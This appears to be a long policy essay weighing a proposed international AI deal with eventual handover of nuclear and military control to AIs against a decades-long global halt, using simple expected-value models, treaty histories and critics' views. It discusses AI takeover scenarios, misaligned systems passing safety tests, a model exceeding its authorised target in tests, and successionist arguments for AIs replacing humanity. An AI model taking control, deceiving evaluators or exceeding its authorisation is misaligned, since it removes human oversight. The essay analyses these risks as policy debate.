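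Their disagreement depends partly on how likely companies are to succeed without a deal. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% with a deal and 50% without one, and a deal is 10% likely. The overall chance is then 53%. If a wave of resignations makes a deal 12% likely but lowers the chance of a good outcome without one to 48%, the overall chance falls to about 52%. But if the chance without a deal starts at 10% and the resignations lower it to 9.6%, the same increase in the likelihood of a deal raises the overall chance from 17% to 18%. So people who think alignment is nearly hopeless under present conditions have good reason to favour quitting, even if it makes the remaining companies less careful.

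Alexander isn't one of them. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good attempt without a deal would succeed at least 90% of the time. In an exchange Zvi quotes, Oliver Habryka called it "incredibly wild" to expect one country to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

### Who supports a halt?

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is strong public support for it. The number of signatures does not measure what share of the public agrees.

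We also can't infer how many experts want a halt from how much they worry about AI. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. In the open letter of July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees asked for an international effort to pace automated research, which is much less than a ban. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thought recent political momentum pointed more towards Plan S than Plan A, but gave no figures.

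According to Scher and colleagues, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. No such treaty is in force today. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with easier steps, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The two countries would later notify each other before large training runs, and then negotiate limits. They could build on a 2024 agreement that restricts AI's control over nuclear weapons, whereas Plan A would give AIs that control in 2040.

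## Is a ten-year delay with handover better than a long halt?

Under Plan A, humans give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons after about eleven years. Under a global halt, humans could take thirty years or more to decide whether to build such AIs. The longer wait gives researchers more time to solve alignment, but only if governments keep their agreement for that long. People who disagree about the two plans mostly differ on how likely governments are to keep it.

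### How the AI 2040 authors rank the plans

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A to avoid both human extinction and a world in which a tiny group controls the only superintelligences. Lifland ranks Plan S, the halt, second to Plan A and well ahead of Plans B, C and D, though he says his co-authors may disagree on the details. He gave Plan A a 42% chance of a great future and Plan B 25%, so he would probably put a halt's chance somewhere in between.

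His main reason is that the deal might not last. He puts the chance that it declines within five years at 35–40%, with a wide margin of error. In about half of those cases it dissolves, and in the rest it survives but becomes much less effective.

If the deal fails after three years, researchers under Plan A will have had much more help than they would have had under a halt, because their AIs kept improving, and they will have studied systems closer to the ones that could take over. Lifland also guesses that a halt is more likely to fail, because better AIs could develop technology that stabilises the deal. Lie detectors might be an example, and Larsen wants people to develop them faster, provided that no single government controls them. Lifland isn't confident that a halt is more likely to fail, since AI progress could also destabilise the deal.

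He thinks the halt's main advantage is simplicity. Under Plan A, regulators have to keep deciding how far to raise the capability ceiling, and one misjudgement could be catastrophic. If he thought the deal was very unlikely to decline, he would rate the two plans about equal and might prefer the halt. Even then, he would want people to build superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years.

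### Four costs of going too slowly

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a plan shouldn't go too slowly, because the biggest risk is that the deal between the two countries falls apart. If they spend fifty years doing nothing with it, he thinks they will probably end up back where they started, so they should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

A hidden project could also catch up, using chips that inspectors never found, though probably not within ten years. One reader inferred from the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, four years after Plan A's handover but only halfway through a thirty-year halt. The reader thought even 2044 was suspiciously late, because the project could copy almost all the algorithms published by others. A halt that banned such research would leave less to copy, but nobody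 else would have AIs that could help find the project or defend against it.

Meanwhile, dangerous AI gets cheaper to train. Another reader estimates that hardware and software each improve between a hundredfold and a thousandfold per decade. Together, these gains would cut the cost of training a system that costs $1 billion today to between $1 million and $10 million in five years. Alexander thinks some cheap measures could slow this trend, but that stopping it might require authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown.

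The last drawback of delay he gives is that other catastrophes become more likely over time. He mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. He doesn't worry much about these over five years. But as alignment research continues, the danger from AI falls while the total danger from everything else rises, and at some point further delay does more harm than good.

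Alexander thinks this last drawback would allow a delay of decades, though not centuries, and cheaper training also leaves people a few decades. So the main reasons to act within about ten years are the deal's fragility and hidden chips.

### How long do such agreements last?

Alexander cites two precedents for a deal collapsing. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

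Neither precedent supports a ten-year plan over a thirty-year one. The START treaties were in force for about thirty years in total, with a gap of just over a year. The Iran deal collapsed so quickly that an eleven-year plan would have failed too. Alexander also leaves out several agreements that lasted longer:

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START and New START | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired three years later |
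| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Antarctic Treaty | Since 1961 | No member has left |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | Since 1970 | North Korea left and built weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |

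Counting START and New START as one, the four agreements that ended were in force for about 93 years in total, which gives a rate of 4.3% a year. Including the three that are still in force lowers the rate to about 1.5%. Seven famous treaties are a tiny sample, and a different seven could give a different rate. Larsen wants a more serious study of how often such deals decline and how far Plan A differs from them.

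The Soviet weapons programme also shows that a treaty can last for decades without stopping what it bans. The treaties that lasted may have been easier to keep. No country stood to get rich or win a war by breaking the Antarctic Treaty, whereas companies and armies badly want better AI. Larsen expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars of pressure on governments to avoid regulation during an intelligence explosion. Plan A might face more of this pressure than a halt would, because the AI industry would keep growing under it.

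### The case for waiting longer

Many supporters of Plan A would also like more time. Zvi says slower would be better if possible, but that the question is what governments can achieve. Lifland's figures leave a 28% chance of an AI takeover under Plan A, so another twenty years of successful research could still prevent a great deal of harm.

Lifland expects advanced AIs to make that research much faster. One critic of Plan A doubts it, because alignment research isn't limited by the things current AIs are good at or soon will be. The critic also doubts that dozens of companies would apply the best safety methods every time, for years. If 30 companies each had a 0.1% chance of a disastrous mistake each year, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years would be 14%, or 53% if each company's annual chance were 0.5%.

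Another reader imagined how hard the regulators' job would be. India's regulator approves a training dataset that makes an Indian company's AI smoother to use, and the company publishes it. Some academics think the AI has also become subtly smarter, although standard tests don't show it. They email the American regulator, which is already dealing with complaints about a biased European AI, a Brazilian one that is too persuasive, and an ocean data centre that harms fish.

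The rule for a halt could be as simple as training no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. A supporter of this rule cites human cloning as something people have largely refrained from doing. But cloning never had a huge industry behind it, and regulators would still have to judge which research to ban.

A halt also avoids a step that people might be unable to reverse. If researchers discover in 2045 that their alignment method was wrong, a world still under a halt can keep waiting, but a world that handed its weapons over to AI systems in 2040 may not be able to get them back. Another critic of Plan A thinks a halt might be slightly worse at preventing extinction but better at preventing permanent disempowerment. This critic expects that humanity would almost certainly get only a tiny share of the universe's resources under Plan A, even if it survived.

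A long halt would also give the public more time to decide. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls handing over control in barely more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". If a deal were signed in 2029, the United States would hold two presidential elections before 2040, compared with seven during a thirty-year halt. At each election, voters could discuss whether they want a handover at all, but they could also elect someone who had promised to leave the deal. Another reader replied to the commenter that a deal against all AI progress can't last for millennia, and that the world would have to choose again when it ended.

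### A simple survival model

A small model with made-up numbers shows how the length of the delay and the risk of collapse trade off. Let S be the chance that the deal survives until the planned end of the delay, and m the risk of catastrophe that remains at that point. Let r be the value of the future if the deal fails early, on a scale where a good future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. The expected value is then:

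V = S(1 − m) + (1 − S)r

Assume that m falls from 0.20 after 11 years to 0.05 after 30 because researchers have had more time, and that r is 0.5 for both plans. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, an 11-year deal has a 57% chance of surviving (0.95¹¹), so V = 0.57 × 0.80 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.67.

| Yearly chance of collapse | 11-year deal survives | Value of 11-year delay | 30-year deal survives | Value of 30-year delay |
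|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 0.67 | 21% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.77 | 74% | 0.83 |

The ten-year delay and the long halt are equally good if the chance of the deal failing is about 2.1% a year. The seven treaties don't settle whether an AI deal's risk would be higher or lower than that, since their failure rate is 4.3% or 1.5% a year depending on which ones we count. Lifland's estimate of a 35–40% chance of decline in five years clearly favors the shorter delay, since it works out to about 8–10% a year, or about 4% if only complete dissolution counts.

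However, at 8% a year, even an eleven-year deal would have only a 40% chance of lasting to the end. Plan A would then depend heavily on what happened after the deal failed early. The yearly risk might also fall over time, as inspectors gain experience and both governments get used to the deal. In that case a long halt would be less fragile than in the model, because most of the danger would come in the first few years of either plan.

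The model assigns the same value to a failed Plan A and a failed halt, which hardly anyone in the debate would accept. Lifland thinks a failed Plan A would leave the world better prepared than a failed halt. Davidson's objection about compute suggests a failed Plan A would be worse, because Plan A builds data centres that would make a later race much faster. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, the long halt is better if a failed Plan A is worth less than about 0.33 and a failed halt is still worth 0.5.

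The answer also depends on the assumption about m. If thirty years of research without better AIs reduced the risk only to 0.20, people would gain nothing by waiting longer than eleven years.

The model also leaves out other catastrophes. Suppose the deal never collapsed, but each year carried some chance of another disaster that aligned superintelligence would have prevented. The extra 19 years would be worthwhile only if that chance was below about 0.9% a year. The model also treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good. Someone who thinks AI rule is a loss even when the AIs are aligned would score Plan A's success below 1, and would accept a greater risk of collapse to avoid AI rule.

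### Bostrom's surgery

The model also gives a good future the same value whether it arrives in 11 years or in 30, although people who die between those dates would live to see only the earlier one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

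Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching now raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is worth taking. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

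This model assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. In the next one, people can wait while researchers reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
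| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits in the table come with slow or moderate progress. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if it is too slow, waiting gains little unless the starting risk is very high.

In this model, waiting stops being worthwhile when another year would lose as many lives as it saves. People have an average of 40 years left to live, so 2.5% die each year. If a launch has a 19% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, another year of research would save 1.9% of people on average. But the 2.5% who died during that year would have had an 81% chance of surviving a launch, so waiting would lose 2.0%. Launching is therefore slightly better than waiting, even at a 19% risk.

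Someone could accept all this and still want a delay about as long as Plan A's. Lifland puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if companies keep racing. If the risk starts there and falls by 10% a year, the model gives a wait of about 13 years.

The assumed constant death rate of 2.5% a year probably makes these waits too short. The current rate is about 0.8%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today are still fairly young. At that rate, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would be about 19 years instead of 9.4. The true figure would be a little lower, since today's population will die faster as it ages.

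### Moving fast, then pausing

In his later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system to study. He sums up the resulting approach, which is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, AGI is five years away. The risk falls by 5% a year until AGI exists, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. From a starting risk of 50%, the best pause before release is 1.3 years.

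Plan A follows a similar order. It stops new training for about a year at the start, but its long pause comes only after AIs match top human experts. A global halt begins before then and gives up the chance to study such systems. But the pauses Bostrom finds best are usually shorter than Plan A's long one, and his example assumes that the real system speeds up safety research, which Plan A's critics dispute.

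Fixed dates also do worse in these models than decisions that respond to evidence. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the five-year example and makes the starting risk unknown, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. *AI 2040* also treats its schedule as provisional. According to Astral Codex Ten, its team would recommend going slower or faster if circumstances in the 2030s required it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, also expects the plan to change as events unfold.

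Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence. In Alexander's account of Plan A, AIs at the level of top experts cure cancer by 2035. If that happened, people would have much less reason to hurry in 2040. A halt would probably bring fewer cures, so more people would die during each year of waiting.

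Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, and warns that a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it. A pause meant to be short could also become permanent.

### Whose lives count?

Zvi calls the paper very bad in *AI #156 Part 2*, mainly because it gives no value to future generations. One reader he cites points out that, on this view, people should accept worldwide infertility in exchange for one extra second of life for everyone alive. Zvi also rejects the figure of 1,400 years, because a world transformed by superintelligence wouldn't have the death rate of today's 20-year-olds. Lowering the figure has a limited effect on the simplest model, since a life expectancy of 400 years would still give a limit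 of 90%.

The critics in Zvi's round-up also doubt that the paper captures what living people want. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, says people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Zvi mentions a poll in which most people would accept less than a 1% risk. He suspects they would accept more if they actually faced the choice, but still not much. Oliver Habryka adds that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

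Bostrom replied that the paper explicitly takes only this one perspective, and that he wouldn't argue it is the correct one or that he would endorse it overall. Zvi accepts that Bostrom said this, but thinks the presentation made it predictable that readers would take the paper as a call to speed up. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, did read it that way. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the position abhorrent and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65.

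Counting future generations would greatly lengthen the best delay. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later, but mentions his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk to humanity's survival. On this view, waiting makes sense as long as a year of research removes more AI risk than the year adds from other such threats. If those threats amount to 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years.

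That assumes they can wait as long as they like. If the agreement might collapse, and a collapse would halve the value of the future, as in the survival model, the best delay is much shorter. Ignoring the other threats, it is about 11 years if the yearly chance of collapse is 5%, and about 23 years if it is 1%.

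## Do these scenarios judge AI rule more kindly than human rule?

To choose between Plan A's handover and a long halt, people have to guess how AIs would use power and how governments would. One objection is that supporters of handover make these guesses by different standards. They assume that the AIs would be aligned, but that governments during a halt would be much like today's, which cheat on treaties and sometimes go to war. An ideal ruler will always look better than a flawed one, so this comparison can't show which course is safer.

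Different critics make different parts of this objection, and Teslo questions the assumption about AIs. In Teslo's summary, the case for handover is that people should let an AI run society once they feel sure enough that it is benevolent, but Teslo finds it unclear how they could ever find that out. Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover, and finds it hard to see where most of humanity would consent to any such arrangement.

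Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the method, saying it isn't very hard to design a scenario that quietly favours one outcome. The AI Futures Project quotes him at length in its reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, and answers that doing this coherently is very difficult, because ideas the group liked often conflicted with another part of the story. Both can be right, because the need for consistency rules out many stories but still leaves the writer free to choose which government behaves wisely.

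### Where the standards differ

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that the dangers of going too slowly, such as cheating, nuclear war and the collapse of the deal, are problems with "misaligned humans". He wants AIs to have the final say once they are fully aligned, to prevent these problems.

The phrase applies the same word to people and machines, which makes the comparison sound more even-handed than it is. The people exist, but nobody has yet built a fully aligned AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's tests without safeguards. Alexander is right that if an AI were trustworthy, it would be a safer guardian of nuclear weapons than an unstable president, but that doesn't mean people should choose a plan that might not produce such an AI.

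Alexander also assumes better human government in Plan A than in the slower plan. In the Plan A story, America makes only good choices, so it keeps the deal for eleven years, shares out enormous wealth sensibly and waits for good evidence before handing anything over. When he argues against going more slowly, he cites the START treaties and the Iran deal, which governments signed and then abandoned. A reader who accepts both passages is comparing eleven years of unusually wise government with several decades of ordinary government. This difference may matter more than the one between humans and AIs, because both plans depend on the same two governments keeping a deal.

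The descriptions of a halt tend to include human failure too. According to Zvi, *AI 2040* predicts that Plan S would be unstable and hard to win support for. Another scenario comes from the writer who worried that chips would stay hidden if the world dismantled its chip industry, and it describes what 2040 might look like after such a halt. The economy has recovered and people have learned to live without computers, but negotiations over how to restart AI research safely drag on and seem unlikely ever to succeed. Meanwhile, a hidden project is a few years from automating AI research. The writer said it wasn't obvious whether things would go this way.

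Someone who preferred a halt could reverse the outcomes. In their story, American and Chinese inspectors come to trust each other over thirty years of a halt, while under Plan A, officials approve a flawed safety case in 2039 because an election is coming. Neither outcome is absurd. *AI 2040* does include branches in which China cheats aggressively and others in which people approve flawed safety cases. But in the main story, which most readers will remember, the governments succeed.

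### The nirvana fallacy

The economist Harold Demsetz described a similar mistake in his 1969 paper *Information and Efficiency*. Kenneth Arrow had argued that private companies would do too little research, because research is risky and inventors can't capture all of its benefits. He suggested that governments pay for more. Demsetz replied that showing a real market falls short of an ideal one doesn't show that a real government would do better. Officials might fund the wrong inventions or waste the money.

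Demsetz used the term "nirvana" approach for comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one, a mistake now called the nirvana fallacy. He recommended comparing real institutions with one another. He also criticised economists who judged institutions as if people could be different, for example less afraid of risk than they are.

Anyone who argues that AIs should control the missiles because governments break treaties commits this fallacy, unless they also say how likely the AIs are to be trustworthy. But opponents of Plan A can make the same mistake. The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare its plan with the best existing rivals rather than with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices.

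The futurist Ramez Naam objects that Plan A's controls on computing violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy. He calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism. Zvi replies that Naam compares Plan A with a future in which companies go at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. Buterin similarly says that the plan's critics call it naive about human cooperation but don't think it naive to assume that the arrival of superintelligence will go well by default.

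Naam doesn't regard the peaceful future as a fantasy, because he thinks diminishing returns make a software-driven intelligence explosion improbable. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of one, along with a risk of losing control and AIs plausibly inclined to do harm. He and Zvi are therefore making different forecasts.

The group's request is fair, but it applies to Plan A as well, because the plan as written assumes a wise America and is also an ideal. A halt run by ordinary governments should be compared with the Plan A that ordinary governments would carry out. In comments that Zvi collects, Greenblatt says the plan would still work reasonably well if governments did only part of it or did it badly, because verification and strong transparency provide much of the benefit on their own. If he is right, the plan depends less on ideal leaders. However, people may be unable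 to reverse a bad handover the way they can repeat a weak inspection the following year.

### Both paths under the same assumptions

A fairer comparison uses the same conditions for both plans. The table below varies whether alignment methods work on the AIs that people eventually build and whether governments act well. Each outcome has an invented score from 0 (a catastrophe) to 1 (a very good future).

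| | Governments act well | Governments act badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment methods work** | **Plan A (1.0):** AIs prevent wars and coups, and humans run ordinary policy. **Halt (0.9):** the deal holds, and people wait decades for the benefits of advanced AI. | **Plan A (0.7):** the deal may fail early, or leaders may make the AIs loyal to themselves, but AIs that already guard the weapons can stop a war. **Halt (0.4):** the deal fails, the race resumes, and a few people end up controlling obedient AIs. |
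| **Alignment methods fail** | **Plan A (0.3):** officials may notice and keep waiting, but good test results may fool them. **Halt (0.8):** nobody builds the AIs while the deal holds. | **Plan A (0):** officials approve AIs that later take over. **Halt (0.2):** the deal fails, and a takeover probably follows some years later. |

Critics object to comparing Plan A's score in the top left with the halt's scores in the right-hand column. Plan A wins that comparison by 1.0 to 0.4 or 1.0 to 0.2. Suppose instead that alignment methods have an 80% chance of working and governments have a 60% chance of acting well, whichever plan they choose. The four outcomes then have probabilities of 48% and 32% in the top row and 12% and 8% in the bottom row. Plan A averages 0.74 and the halt 0.67, so most of the gap disappears. If alignment methods have only a 60% chance of working, the halt wins by 0.64 to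 0.60. The two plans score equally when that chance is about 68%.

Plan A compares best with the halt if AIs are trustworthy and humans aren't, which is the world Alexander describes when he writes about misaligned humans. The halt compares best if humans are reliable and alignment is too hard. Supporters of each plan are likely to find the world that favors their plan the most vivid, and can win the argument by describing it well.

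A low opinion of governments favours handover in this model. For Plan A to be better, alignment methods would need more than an 83% chance of working if governments were certain to act well, but only a 40% chance if governments were certain to act badly. Supporters of handover can therefore fairly cite human failures, provided they apply the same failures to their own plan.

But the model treats alignment and government as independent, which they aren't. A government that breaks treaties is also likely to underfund safety research and accept weak evidence. This could push the chance of successful alignment below 40% in the cases where Alexander most wants AIs to take over.

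The scores in the upper right of the table also depend on what "aligned" means. AIs that obey a tiny group could let that group take over the world. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that even AIs aligned to their users and developers would gradually disempower humans, who would be unlikely to survive this for long. Anyone who accepts that argument should score Plan A well below 0.7 in that part of the table, unless the AIs are loyal to something broader than their users and developers.

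### A handover that depends on evidence

Defenders of Plan A can reply that they don't assume the AIs are aligned. Alexander would hand over control only once people are very certain of it, and in ITmedia's summary, the transfer of military control also depends on confirmed safety. If the evidence never became good enough, the pause would continue. Under this rule, it is reasonable to expect the AIs in charge after a handover to be trustworthy, because people wouldn't have handed control to any others.

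This reply shifts the assumption from the AIs to the people who judge them. Suppose 70% of the AI systems proposed for a handover are aligned, and careful officials approve 90% of the aligned systems and 20% of the misaligned ones. Out of every 100 systems, they approve 63 aligned and 6 misaligned, so an approved system has a 91% chance of being aligned. If careless officials instead approved 60% of the misaligned systems, 18 would get through and the chance would fall to 78%. Neither figure is close to "very certain", and the difference between them comes entirely from how carefully the officials screen the systems. Scenarios that allow for carelessness in the people who run a halt should also allow for it in the people who approve a handover.

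A better reply is that the authors' estimates include these failures, even though the main story doesn't. Lifland gives Plan A less than an even chance of a great future, and only guesses that a halt would be more likely to fail. The charge of unequal standards applies much more to the story, and to Alexander's argument for it, than to Lifland's ranking. Readers who know only the story will think handover is more likely to go well than the authors do.

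Supporters of Plan A can also point out that a halt needs good government for longer. Over thirty years, leaders would have nearly three times as long to cheat or lose interest. But a halt is also simpler to run, so it is less demanding for officials each year. Soares, too, has a low opinion of human judgement, and for that reason he puts more hope in a shutdown than in Plan A.

According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's essay on unilateral stopping groups Plans A and S together as attempts at a global pause that would be better than continued racing.

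### Does Plan A trust governments too much?

Krier thinks the scenarios are too kind to human institutions. He says they underestimate the horrors of authoritarianism and ignore what he calls "institutional misalignment". In his view, the worst abuses came more often from the state than from commerce, and Plan A would give the state the tools for deep repression. He adds that Plan A's inspection system is designed to catch countries that break the deal and does little to stop officials from abusing their powers.

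The group replies that the American government already has most of this power. It can look inside data centres, and the president can commandeer a company or use export controls to stop it from releasing a model. The monitoring devices in Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what only the American government can see now. A commenter was unconvinced because a president who uses such powers today loses political support and may also lose in court. One of the scenario's writers conceded that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

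Critics accuse Plan A of trusting humans both too little and too much, but the two complaints concern different years. Until 2040, the plan relies on governments to control the world's chips and decide which research is too dangerous. After that, it gives AIs the final say over the missiles because human leaders might misuse them. A defender of Plan A could answer that nobody has a trustworthy AI to put in charge before 2040, and that rival inspectors and public research would keep governments honest in the meantime. But if those checks work well enough for eleven years, a supporter of a halt can reasonably ask why they would stop working after 2040.

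The authors are much less generous to AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian report on the scenario, Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of this lead it would give up for safety. Around 40% of them worked at leading AI companies. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, which would leave one month for extra caution. A show of hands at a talk isn't strong evidence, but some of it comes from people who know the companies well. The main story assumes a wise American government without any comparable evidence.

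### Are the authors too hard on AI?

The *AI 2040* team is not optimistic about AI in general. Qubit reports that members of the team put the chance of misaligned AI causing literal human extinction at 10–30%. It adds that this view isn't extreme among AI safety researchers, but is far from a consensus among scientists as a whole. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic. Twyman's *The Rest of the Story* quotes him as giving a 70% chance that AI goes "horribly wrong", with human extinction as an example.

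Someone can have these fears and still want a handover later, just as someone who thinks most hastily built bridges would collapse can be willing to drive over one that engineers have tested for ten years. The disagreement is about whether anyone can test an AI that well.

Some readers think the scenario is unfair to AIs. John Wittle, whose comments Zvi collects, complains that its humans treat AIs as hostile adversaries right up to the end. He says it includes a great deal about making AIs trustworthy but nothing about making humans trustworthy to the AIs. He doubts that anyone can get genuine cooperation from an adversary by forcibly programming it in. Zvi thinks questions like this deserve much more attention, but notes that humans would have no leverage left after the handover, so their cooperation from then on would hardly matter. If Wittle is right, kinder treatment of AIs before 2040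 might make a good handover more likely.

Krier rejects the "Sand God" view of AI, in which a superintelligence is a single being with its own drives and a natural tendency to be misaligned. He prefers the researcher Eric Drexler's account, in which very capable AI needn't take that form. The group replies that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals. This answers the objection that it expects only one AI, but not Krier's broader doubt about whether AIs must have goals that would lead to a takeover. If he is right, people could use superintelligent tools without fearing them or making them rulers, and both plans address the wrong problem.

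The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the fears for a different reason. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. In his view, people who predict doom instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander answers in an open letter that his argument needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will keep improving until they surpass humans. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper arguing that machines could never be larger than humans because objects can be large in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is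 obviously bigger than a person.

This is a good answer about ability, and the progress of the past few years supports it. But it doesn't establish what AIs will want, and it doesn't fully answer Pinker's point about experiments, since even a brilliant AI may have to wait months to learn whether a drug works or a policy reduces crime. That limit would make AIs both less dangerous and less impressive as rulers. Someone who expects AIs to be capable of killing everyone, and of governing superbly if aligned, is at least consistent about their abilities.

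Humans might deserve more credit as well. Twyman remains optimistic after hearing Kokotajlo's warnings, because people avoided nuclear war during the Cold War and came through Covid. That record is encouraging, but it exaggerates how safe human rule is. Nobody would be here to look back on a nuclear war that had killed everyone, so a fair estimate would also count the near misses.

### Disagreements about values

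Two people could agree on every probability in the table and still choose different plans. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* distinguishes objections that Plan A would fail to achieve its authors' goals from objections that it would destroy things the critic cares about. Better estimates could fix unequal standards, which are a problem of the first kind, but wouldn't settle disputes of the second kind.

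Amodei raises an objection of the second kind in a statement that Zvi quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*. He says advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it were true, and says the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. The case for autocracy often rested on a nirvana comparison between a wise king and a quarrelsome assembly, but Amodei would reject even an AI ruler as good as promised.

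Someone who shares his view would give Plan A a lower score in the table even when everything goes to plan. If Plan A's two scores in the top row fall from 1.0 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.5, its average falls from 0.74 to 0.58, and the halt has the higher average with the original probabilities of 80% and 60%.

Others, such as Bentham's Bulldog, want AIs to look for the right moral answers. For them, keeping humans in charge is itself a loss, because humans may never correct their moral mistakes. An essay published by Forethought notes that someone could oppose any handover and still think that, if one happens, the AIs should be able to reflect on morality.

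### Successionism

Successionism goes much further, holding that AIs could replace humanity altogether and that this could be a good outcome. Teslo says the view is not popular or common, but reports overhearing people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. Its best-known supporter was Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Teslo, Elon Musk first took an interest in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism.

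Teslo's main example is *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who suggests that humanity may fulfil its purpose by creating its successors. Davis writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk now uses the same comparison and has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo takes this to mean that Musk has accepted the possibility he once opposed.

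People can expect AIs to replace humans without welcoming it. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) predicts that machines, or some hybrid of humans and machines, will probably succeed humanity in the long run because they are much better suited to space, but leaves open whether that would be good. geohot, who builds hardware for a living, also thinks supply chains and faulty parts will prevent any sudden takeover.

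A successionist might argue that it matters how much knowledge, happiness or beauty exists, not which species enjoys it. If AIs could live richer lives than humans and be far more numerous, a universe full of them might contain more of these goods. People already accept a mild version of this idea when they are glad that their descendants will replace them.

Even by this measure of value, the successors might not be better. Nobody knows whether AIs are conscious, and if they aren't, a galaxy full of their factories might contain nobody who could enjoy anything. Assuming that they would be better repeats the nirvana fallacy by comparing imaginary AI successors with actual humans. The comparison with descendants is also weak, because children can normally replace their parents without killing them, and the eight billion people alive now have an interest in what happens to them, whatever comes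 afterwards.

Teslo thinks there is little to say to people who welcome human extinction, and addresses everyone else, who may want humanity to continue simply because they are attached to their own kind or want their children to have a future. A successionist could call these reasons mere partiality, but most people think it is right to care especially about their own children and don't expect to have to prove their children are better than everyone else's.

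In practice, the difference between successionism and Alexander's case for handover depends on what people tell the AIs to do. AIs that must protect humans can't decide to replace them. But if people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, or to act on whatever moral conclusions it reaches, they are relying on it not to conclude that humans should be replaced.

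## Can humans stay in charge of a world with superintelligence?

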